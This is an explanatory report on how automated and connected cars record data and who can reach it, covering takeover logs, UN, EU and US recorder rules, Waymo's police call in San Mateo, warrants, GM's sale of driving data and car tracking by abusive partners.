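| 17:42:08 | Takeover request | Unexpected event |
| 17:42:13 | System switched off | Override by steering |
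| 17:42:15 | Event data recorder triggered | |

The log shows that the automation had been driving for more than ten minutes, that the car signalled the commuter to take over about seven seconds before the crash, and that an input on the steering wheel switched the system off about two seconds before the crash. The car recorded no suppressed input, emergency manoeuvre or severe failure. If the log is accurate, the commuter was driving when the car hit the trailer.

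The log doesn't show whether she could have avoided the trailer. Each timestamp may be wrong by up to a second, so the two-second gap could have been anything from almost nothing to four seconds. At 100 km/h, a car would travel between 0 and 111 metres in that time. Hard braking from that speed takes about 48 metres, so she might have had more than enough room to stop, or no room at all.

The event data recorder can narrow this down. The Mach-E's recorder saved the steering angle ten times a second and the speed five times a second. A similar recorder in the commuter's car would cover the last three seconds of automation and her two seconds of driving, and would show when she turned the wheel and whether she braked. A driver-facing camera might show whether she was looking at the road when she turned the wheel, or had grabbed it while reaching for her phone.

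The car's own performance is harder to judge. "Unexpected event" could mean roadworks, bad weather, missing lane markings or a fallen load, and the log doesn't record when the sensors first detected the trailer. If they could have detected it ten seconds earlier, the manufacturer bears much of the blame for a crash that happened while a human was driving. TRL's collision investigators expect that the recorder's data will not be enough to answer every relevant question, such as whether the car should have avoided a collision, so the police will still need traditional methods and other data.

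APIL proposes that the company behind the system remain liable until someone confirms a safe handover. That seems fair to a driver who has had two seconds to understand the road, but Regulation 157 only requires a record of the system switching off, not of a safe handover. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the UN working party that oversees these rules accepted that people may use the data to settle liability, but said this was not the main aim.

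### Seven seconds either side

The UN rules of June 2026 for automated driving systems require continuous data as well as a list of events. UNECE's *DSSAD guidance document* calls for time-stamped entries when a feature switches on or off, leaves its operating limits or responds to a failure. When an event such as a collision triggers the recorder, it must also save continuous motion and sensor data from the vehicle.

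GlobalAutoRegs reports that in April the drafters corrected the text of Regulation 185, which is not yet in force, to require visual images from seven seconds before the trigger to seven seconds after. A proposal in May made the same change to the parallel global technical regulation. In the commuter's crash, images of the road would start at 17:42:08, just as the car issued its takeover request. They could show whether the trailer was in plain view by then, but not whether it had been visible earlier. If a driver used a full ten-second takeover period and then crashed, the images would start after the request.

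According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary of the guidance, the car may store the data on board or elsewhere, and a car with manual controls must let its user see on the display when a feature was switched on or off. The user could then check part of the record without asking the manufacturer. Storing data outside the car protects it from fire. UNECE's *Event Data Recorders/Data Storage Systems for Automated Driving* (2026) notes that in February the drafters had still not agreed on fire-resistant storage. But storage outside the car can leave the manufacturer holding the main evidence about its own liability, as happened with Tesla in *Benavides*.

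### Europe's closed loop

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/2144* (2019) requires new vehicles to have drowsiness and distraction warnings. These systems may not record continuously, or keep anything beyond what they need for their purpose within a "closed-loop system", in which data pass only from the sensor to the software that triggers warnings. Third parties may not have access to the data at any time, and the systems must delete the data immediately after processing. More detailed rules require the drowsiness warning to work without biometric information, including facial recognition.

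The regulation doesn't define "third party", but a system that sent data about a driver's gaze to the manufacturer would hardly count as closed-loop. A bigger gap is that the restrictions apply to the two warning systems, not to the camera. A manufacturer might use the same camera for video calls, or to check whether the driver of a Level 3 car is available to take over. The regulation lists that check separately, without the closed-loop wording, so general data protection law has to cover it.

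The driver can't switch off a car's event data recorder, which must record speed, braking, the car's position and tilt on the road, and the state of its safety systems. The recorder must not store the last four digits of the vehicle identification number or anything else that could identify the car or its owner. National authorities may receive the data only for accident research and analysis, which includes approving vehicle systems.

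These limits are a bigger problem for a driver who needs to prove what happened in one crash than for a researcher comparing many. Regulation 157's log partly fills the gap for Level 3 cars because it contains dates and times. But when someone reads the log together with the event data recorder, national or regional law may require the car to replace those dates and times with the number of seconds before the crash. This preserves the order of events, so the commuter's log would still show a takeover request seven seconds before impact.

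### Who owns the data in the United States?

Under the US federal Driver Privacy Act of 2015, the data in an event data recorder belong to the car's owner or, if the car is leased, to the lessee. Anyone else needs the owner's consent or a court's authority to retrieve the data, unless another exception in the Act applies. These exceptions include emergency medical care, and federal safety investigations and traffic research that do not reveal the owner's identity.

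The Act covers only a small part of what a modern car records. It uses the definition of an event data recorder from a federal regulation, Part 563, which excludes audio and video. The Act therefore doesn't cover the image of the Mach-E's driver, and it most likely doesn't cover the location and driving data on a manufacturer's servers. Ownership of the recorder's data also depends on who owns the car, not who is in it. A robotaxi belongs to the fleet company, so its passenger owns none of the data, and neither does someone who borrows a friend's car.

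For everything else, Americans depend mainly on state privacy laws and the companies' own policies. Waymo lets residents of some states request a copy or deletion of their personal information, subject to exceptions. Tesla has told owners that cabin camera images stay in the car unless the owner switches on data sharing. Companies can change such policies, but manufacturers can't waive Europe's closed-loop rule.

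American rules also leave gaps in the evidence. Part 563 requires manufacturers to make a tool for reading event data recorders commercially available, but no federal rule requires a car to record what its driver assistance was doing. Investigators needed help from Ford and its supplier, and a tool that is not on sale, to read the Mach-E's driver-monitoring module. The NTSB has asked NHTSA to make new Level 2 cars record when the system was available or engaged, when it would not switch on, what alerts it gave and what faults it had, all of which can be recorded without a picture of the driver.

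### What privacy costs an investigator

Processing images in the car and keeping only the results protects the driver's privacy best, because no pictures remain for anyone to leak or demand. But investigators then have to trust the software's interpretation. In the Philadelphia crash, only the one saved image showed what was probably a phone in the driver's hand. Without it, the NTSB would have had a record of an apparently attentive driver and much less reason to criticise the monitoring. A single image can also mislead. In the one from San Antonio, the driver's left eye appears closed and his right eye is partly open, which might be drowsiness or a blink.

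A recording of only five seconds around a crash reveals very little about a person's life, but it also leaves out what happened earlier. Investigators know about the San Antonio driver's two alerts, the first 29 seconds before impact, only because Ford had collected the data remotely. A rolling 30-second memory would have captured both alerts without keeping a history of where he had been.

Blurring faces and number plates in stored images removes less useful evidence when the camera points outwards than when it points into the cabin. An investigator can still measure where a pedestrian was and how fast she was walking, but can't tell whether she had seen the car or trace a driver who fled. Inside the cabin, blurring the driver's face removes the evidence of where the driver was looking, which is usually the reason for keeping the image. A company could instead encrypt the original image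 and give the key to an independent body, which would release the key only after a crash.

Removing names and identification numbers lets researchers study many crashes without knowing who was involved, but makes it harder to match a record with a police report or an injury. It also gives people little protection if the data include precise locations, because the house a car leaves every morning is a fairly good clue to who drives it. Ford removes identities from the data it uses for testing, but can still link a particular car to its data for an investigation.

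For a privately owned car, a reasonable compromise would be to store about 30 seconds of encrypted images and alerts in the car, overwrite them continuously and save them only after a crash. The European Union's deletion rule appears to forbid this for images from a distraction-warning system, even if the driver wants them as proof that she was watching the road.

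## How does the record reach police, insurers and others?

If a recording stays in the car until new images overwrite it, almost nobody else sees it. Once a company can watch the camera or store its images, others can get the data in four ways: the company may volunteer it or sell it, a court may compel the company to hand it over, or someone may look at it or pass it on without permission. A rule against one of these does little to prevent the others. For example, a company that demands a warrant from every detective can still call the police about its own passengers.

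### The San Mateo call

At about 2:10 p.m. on Monday 6 July 2026, a Waymo employee called the police in San Mateo, California, about two passengers who appeared drunk and seemed to be firing a gun out of the window. According to the police account in FOX LA's *Teens detained in California after drinking alcohol, shooting toy guns in Waymo* (2026), staff saw on the cabin camera that the passengers raised and lowered a black "firearm", passed it back and forth and hid it from passers-by. Staff also saw it recoil.

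Waymo staff kept watching and gave the police updates. Jeanine Luna, a police spokesperson, said Waymo disabled the car and used a "ruse" (Phan, 2026, *Waymo calls San Mateo police on teens for drinking, shooting toy guns*). Waymo told the passengers that the car was having trouble, which gave officers time to get into position. The car had stopped in a shopping-centre car park, and *Police detain 2 teens after a joy ride in a Waymo* (Ding, 2026) reports that Waymo forced it there remotely. Waymo says its remote staff do not drive the cars, so they may have changed the car's destination and then held it still.

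A police video shows at least five officers and a dog approaching the car with weapons raised, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo reports teen riders for bad behavior and delivers them to the police* (2026). Phan mentions stun guns, while 404 Media's *Cops Say Waymo Snitched on Teens for Allegedly Drinking* describes drawn guns. The officers ordered out two 15-year-old boys, searched the car, and found an open container of alcohol and a painted-over toy gun that fires Orbeez, soft beads that swell in water. Nobody was injured. The police released the boys to their parents without arresting them, and asked Waymo for the cabin video so that prosecutors could consider charges such as underage drinking.

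It is still unclear how Waymo first noticed the boys. The police told NPR that Waymo's systems had detected the behaviour and triggered a safety response, but Luna told Phan she was not sure how the company found out. A bystander had photographed the boys hanging out of the windows, so someone in the street may have reported them. Waymo did not answer Ding's question about this. Waymo may be using software to check every ride for misconduct, or its staff may have opened the camera only after a complaint.

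### Was Waymo right to call?

Luna called the police response "wholly appropriate", because officers had received a report that people who might be intoxicated were shooting a firearm from a moving vehicle. She also said Waymo was right to call. That is hard to dispute given what its staff believed, since someone firing a real gun from a car could kill a passer-by within seconds. Even the beads can injure people when fired from a moving car or once they have dried and hardened.

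Waymo declined to discuss the case and referred reporters to its policies. Its support staff may open live video "in more urgent circumstances". Waymo also says it may disclose personal information to protect the safety, rights or property of the company, its customers or others, and to enforce its customer agreements. These terms would cover far less serious conduct than apparent gunfire, so a passenger can't tell from them when staff would call the police.

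Alessandro Acquisti, the MIT professor, told NPR that laws already govern when a carrier has a duty to report or protect. He is concerned that companies could use such duties as a pretext for the "blanket, indiscriminate accumulation of identifiable data". Irina Raicu, director of the Internet Ethics program at Santa Clara University, said that being alone in a car makes passengers think it is private. Mehta writes in *When Your Self-driving Cab Calls the Cops on You* that riders may technically have agreed to surveillance by clicking through the terms, but few read them closely or expect staff to stop their ride and report them.

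The San Mateo call does not justify recording every trip. Staff acted on live images and would have seen the same thing even if the car had stored nothing. The stored video became useful only afterwards, when the police were considering charges. A car could meet that need by starting to save video when an employee opens the camera.

### What a warrant can and cannot get

Waymo is much less forthcoming when the police approach it first. Gizmodo's *Waymo Says You’re Not Getting Its Footage Without a Warrant* reports that Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, said the company would challenge, limit or reject requests without a valid legal basis, such as a warrant or court order. In ABC15's *Law enforcement using Waymo video footage to solve cases*, a sergeant in Mesa, Arizona, says detectives usually establish probable cause (good reason to think the video contains evidence of a crime),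 draft a warrant and have a judge sign it before Waymo releases the video.

The judge's review matters because a fleet of camera cars films many people who have nothing to do with a crime. Phoenix New Times quotes an early warrant from police in Chandler, Arizona, for "any and all surveillance video" from any Waymo van in the area of an incident. Such a request could also cover everyone the vans had passed. During protests in Los Angeles in 2025, demonstrators vandalised Waymos, apparently because they feared police could use the video, though NPR found no evidence that police had done so.

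The footage can help police. Mesa police used it to convict a motorcyclist who had shown a gun to a Waymo employee after a dispute on the road. Waymo contacted the police itself but still required a warrant for the video. 404 Media's *LAPD Publishes Crime Footage It Got From a Waymo Driverless Car* reported that in 2025 Los Angeles police obtained footage of a human driver hitting a pedestrian and fleeing, then posted it on YouTube to ask for help identifying the driver.

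We don't know how often this happens. Motor1's *Woman Gets In A Waymo—Then The Car Starts Interrogating Her* mentions at least nine search warrants. Google's transparency report covers Waymo, which has the same parent company, and counts nearly 290,000 government requests for user information in the first half of 2025. Google disclosed some information in more than 80 percent of cases, but the total covers all its platforms, so we can learn almost nothing from it about robotaxis.

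Police also can't use a warrant to get video that no longer exists. In January 2026 a burglar stole clothing from a yoga studio in San Francisco and left in a Waymo. Jacobs reports in *A thief used a Waymo as a getaway car* that Waymo no longer had the cabin video when police filed a warrant in April. It still had video from the outside cameras, but had blurred the faces. The account used to order the ride didn't help the investigation, and nearly six months after the burglary the police had not publicly identified a suspect. The detective said he would have expected a crime involving a Waymo to be easier to solve.

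The police waited about three months to file the warrant, so they were partly responsible for the loss of the video. Keeping every passenger's video for longer would be a disproportionate response to this theft, which the studio's manager said was mostly of men's shorts. Detectives could instead ask Waymo, within a day or two of a crime, to save the video from one car while they apply for a warrant. Waymo would keep the recording but not hand it over until a judge approved the warrant. Police already use a cruder method with privately owned cars. Slashdot's *A San Francisco Burglar Escaped in a Robotaxi* quotes a San Francisco Chronicle report that they sometimes get a warrant to tow a car so that they don't lose its video.

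### Unanswered requests in Phoenix

Complaints from the Phoenix area are harder to explain by privacy alone. The Phoenix Focal's *Waymo Hit-and-Run Cases Stall as Police Requests for Camera Footage Go Unanswered* (2026) describes police records of drivers who hit Waymos and fled. In Chandler in 2023, a passenger photographed the other car's number plate and gave it to police. Officers repeatedly asked Waymo for video but never received it, and the case went inactive. In Mesa in 2024, a Waymo representative cited privacy concerns and identified the other vehicle only as a silver Honda SUV, and the officer closed the case.

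Of 88 Waymo crashes reported to police in the area between September 2020 and December 2024, 43 were hit-and-runs. Per mile, that is 2.4 times the rate for other drivers in the county. Waymo says this may be because it reports crashes more consistently than the public does, which is plausible because drivers often don't report minor damage such as a scraped bumper.

If the officers sent ordinary requests without warrants, Waymo was following its stated policy. But the policy seems too strict for these cases. Waymo owned the damaged car, and the most useful evidence was often a number plate on a public road. Another car owner would probably hand over footage of it without being asked. Waymo could do the same after cropping out its passengers and passers-by, which would protect the privacy of almost everyone except the driver who fled.

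Two outside experts suspect other motives. Josh Kolsrud, a former prosecutor, thinks Waymo may be trying to limit its liability. Missy Cummings, who testified for the plaintiffs in *Benavides*, suggests that footage could reveal "phantom braking", in which an automated car brakes for something that isn't there. Phantom braking might help explain why other drivers hit the cars from behind. Neither expert offered evidence of Waymo's motives. But the company decides which recordings to volunteer, and outsiders can't tell whether it withholds footage for its passengers' sake or its own.

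### How General Motors sold its customers' driving

The largest known sale of driving data involved ordinary, human-driven cars. From 2016 to 2024, General Motors (GM) enrolled millions of customers in Smart Driver, a feature it presented as a way to improve their driving. GM sold the data to brokers, companies that compile and resell information about people, and the brokers sold it to insurers. Nearly 10.3 million drivers were affected, according to *States Say GM Will Pay $220M To Settle Driver Privacy Claims* (Steele, 2026).

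According to the states' complaint, summarised in National Law Review's *General Motors Inks $220M Settlement Over Drivers’ Data* (2026), GM recorded a car's precise location every three seconds while the car was on, and linked it to the owner's name and address. GM also recorded hard braking, hard cornering, speeding, late-night driving and seat belt use. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, said that insurers used reports based on such data to set prices and deny cover. One customer told GM, "I pay you, now you're making me pay more to my insurance company."

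Most of these people never made a real choice. The Oregon Attorney General's *Oregon wins $10M in driver data case* (2026) explains that most joined at the dealership, through a single sign-up that also covered OnStar, GM's emergency and navigation service. Sales staff's bonuses depended partly on enrolling customers, and in many cases staff allegedly accepted the terms on the customer's behalf. GM's app also wrongly showed more than 370,000 drivers as not enrolled. GM later removed these drivers from the programme without telling them, but left their data with the brokers and insurers.

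The FTC announced its case in January 2025 and made its order against GM final a year later. The FTC order has these main terms:

- For five years, GM may not give location or driving data to consumer reporting agencies, the companies that compile reports on individuals for insurers and lenders.
- For 20 years, GM must get a customer's express consent before it collects, uses or shares data from a connected car. There are exceptions, such as sending a car's location to emergency services.
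- GM must let customers in the United States request a copy of their data and ask GM to delete it. They must also be able to opt out of the collection of location and driving data, with limited exceptions, and to switch off precise location tracking if the car has the technology.

In May 2026 GM agreed to pay California a $12.75 million penalty over its data sales. dpa-AFX's *GM Hit With $12.75 Mln Penalty In California Over Secret Data Sales* reports that GM must also ask the brokers LexisNexis and Verisk to delete the data they bought. On 29 October GM agreed to pay $220 million to a coalition of 36 attorneys general. In a statement quoted in FOX 2 Detroit's *GM reaches $220M settlement with Michigan, 35 other states*, GM said it ended Smart Driver in 2024 and is committed to being clear about how it uses data.

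GM earned about $20 million from the sales, or roughly $2 per driver, and the October settlement costs it about $21 per driver. That should discourage other manufacturers, although a driver whose premium rose by $200 a year lost far more than $21.

Insurers have a reasonable argument for using driving data, because careful drivers could pay less and reckless ones would have a reason to slow down. That argument supports programmes that people knowingly join, but even then the data can mislead. A record of hard braking does not show whether the driver was careless or was avoiding a child. The owner may not have been driving, and in a car with driver assistance, the automation may have braked. An insurer that charges the owner for hard braking should at least know whether the owner, another driver or the automation braked.

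California law already prevented insurers from using the data to set rates. This protected drivers' premiums there even while GM was selling their data, whether or not they had read the terms at the dealership. The law did not protect their privacy, because the brokers still learned where they had been.

### Staff who look and partners who track

A company that keeps its data from insurers can still fail to control how its own staff use it. In April 2023 Reuters reported that Tesla employees had shared customers' recordings with one another on an internal messaging system between 2019 and 2022. The employees labelled images to train the software to recognise things such as pedestrians and road signs. Former employees described videos of a naked man approaching a car and of a Tesla hitting a child on a bicycle. Some employees added captions to images to make jokes.

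Tesla had told customers that the recordings were anonymous, but several former employees said the software they used could show where a recording was made. Reuters spoke to more than a dozen former employees but could not obtain the images, so its account depends on their memories. Within days of the report, an owner sued Tesla on behalf of other customers.

These employees needed to see some recordings to do their work, so a ban on outside access would not have stopped them. A company can blur people before staff see the images, hide the location, log who opens each file and prevent copying.

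An abusive partner may also be able to track a car without hacking into anything. Many manufacturers offer an app that shows where the car is and can unlock it, and the person who set up the account often keeps access after a separation. In December 2023 Kashmir Hill reported in The New York Times that Christine Dowdall, a woman in Louisiana, had found that her estranged husband could track her Mercedes. She had a restraining order and sole use of the car, but Mercedes would not remove his access because he was the registered customer.

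In a US case that Reuters reported the same month, a woman sued Tesla for leaving her husband with access to their car after she had reported his abuse. Tesla pointed out that he was a co-owner, and the court ruled for the company. A manufacturer can't easily judge which partner is telling the truth, and cutting off an owner on request could let a thief or an abuser lock out the victim.

California responded in 2024 with a law that relies on documents instead of the manufacturer's judgement. A driver who supplies evidence, such as a court order giving her possession of the car, can require the company to end another person's remote access within two business days. The same year, the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American telecommunications, proposed giving abuse survivors some of the protections in connected cars that they have on shared phone plans.

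Two days is a long time for someone fleeing an abuser. A switch inside the car would turn off location sharing at once, provided it doesn't require the account holder's password. Using the switch might also alert the abuser that the person is leaving, so the app should not show who used it or where.

### What should happen before a company calls the police?

Waymo's staff did little that a human driver would not have done. A taxi driver who saw a passenger apparently firing a gun would probably call the police too, and might pretend that the engine was failing. But a remote employee may open the camera in any of thousands of cars without the passengers knowing, and a court can demand any video the company keeps, whereas a taxi driver keeps none.

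A robotaxi company should tell riders on the booking screen, as well as in the terms, that staff can watch them live and may call the police. The car could also show a light whenever someone is watching. Staff might need to turn the light off if they see what looks like a weapon, but such cases would be rare.

Software should not be able to call the police by itself. If it wrongly detected a gun on one in 10,000 of Waymo's 15 million trips a year, it would raise 1,500 false alarms, or about four a day. Passengers very rarely fire guns from taxis, so almost every alarm would be false, and each false alarm could send armed officers to innocent passengers.

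Human review would remove most of those errors, but not all. An employee watched the boys in San Mateo and still reported a toy as a firearm. Waymo does not normally record sound in the cabin, so the employee may have seen a recoil without hearing whether there was a shot. Opening a voice call might have revealed the mistake, since a real gun fired inside a car is extremely loud.

The wording of the report also matters, because officers prepare for what they are told. Staff could have said that the object looked like a gun but might be a toy, and that the passengers looked about 15. They may have, but the police descriptions of the call mention only a firearm and possible intoxication. A second employee could check the video while the first is on the phone, so that the review doesn't delay an urgent call.

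The threshold for calling should depend on the danger to people, not on whether a passenger has broken the company's rules:

| What staff see | First response | Police |
|---|---|---|
| Teenagers drinking | Speak to them, and end the ride somewhere safe if necessary | Not for the drinking alone |
| A passenger who does not wake up | Speak to her, then call an ambulance | Only if the ambulance crew asks |
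| Someone slashing the seats | Tell him to stop, and save the video | Afterwards, as for any damaged property |
| Passengers firing beads at cyclists | Stop the car and tell them why | Yes, if they could injure someone |
| Someone firing what looks like a real gun | Call at once while a colleague checks the video | Yes, saying what is uncertain |

Where Waymo offers accounts for teenagers, its policy also allows it to share live trip details and incidents with the linked parent's account. Nobody has said whether the San Mateo boys were using a teen account.

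Luna stressed that the boys were not locked in and could have left before the police arrived. This matters because a company that locked its passengers in would be detaining them. But the boys had little reason to leave, because they had been told that the car was having trouble and did not know that armed officers were on the way.

The ruse kept the boys calm in a car park, which protected people nearby. If the gun had been real, telling them about the police might have provoked them to shoot or run. But passengers may stop believing what support staff tell them. A rider who remembers San Mateo might run into traffic when an agent truthfully tells her to stay inside because the car has a fault. Staff should therefore deceive passengers only when they reasonably fear for someone's life, and the company should tell the passengers afterwards what it did and why. In less serious cases, an agent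 can say that the ride is over and that the doors are open.
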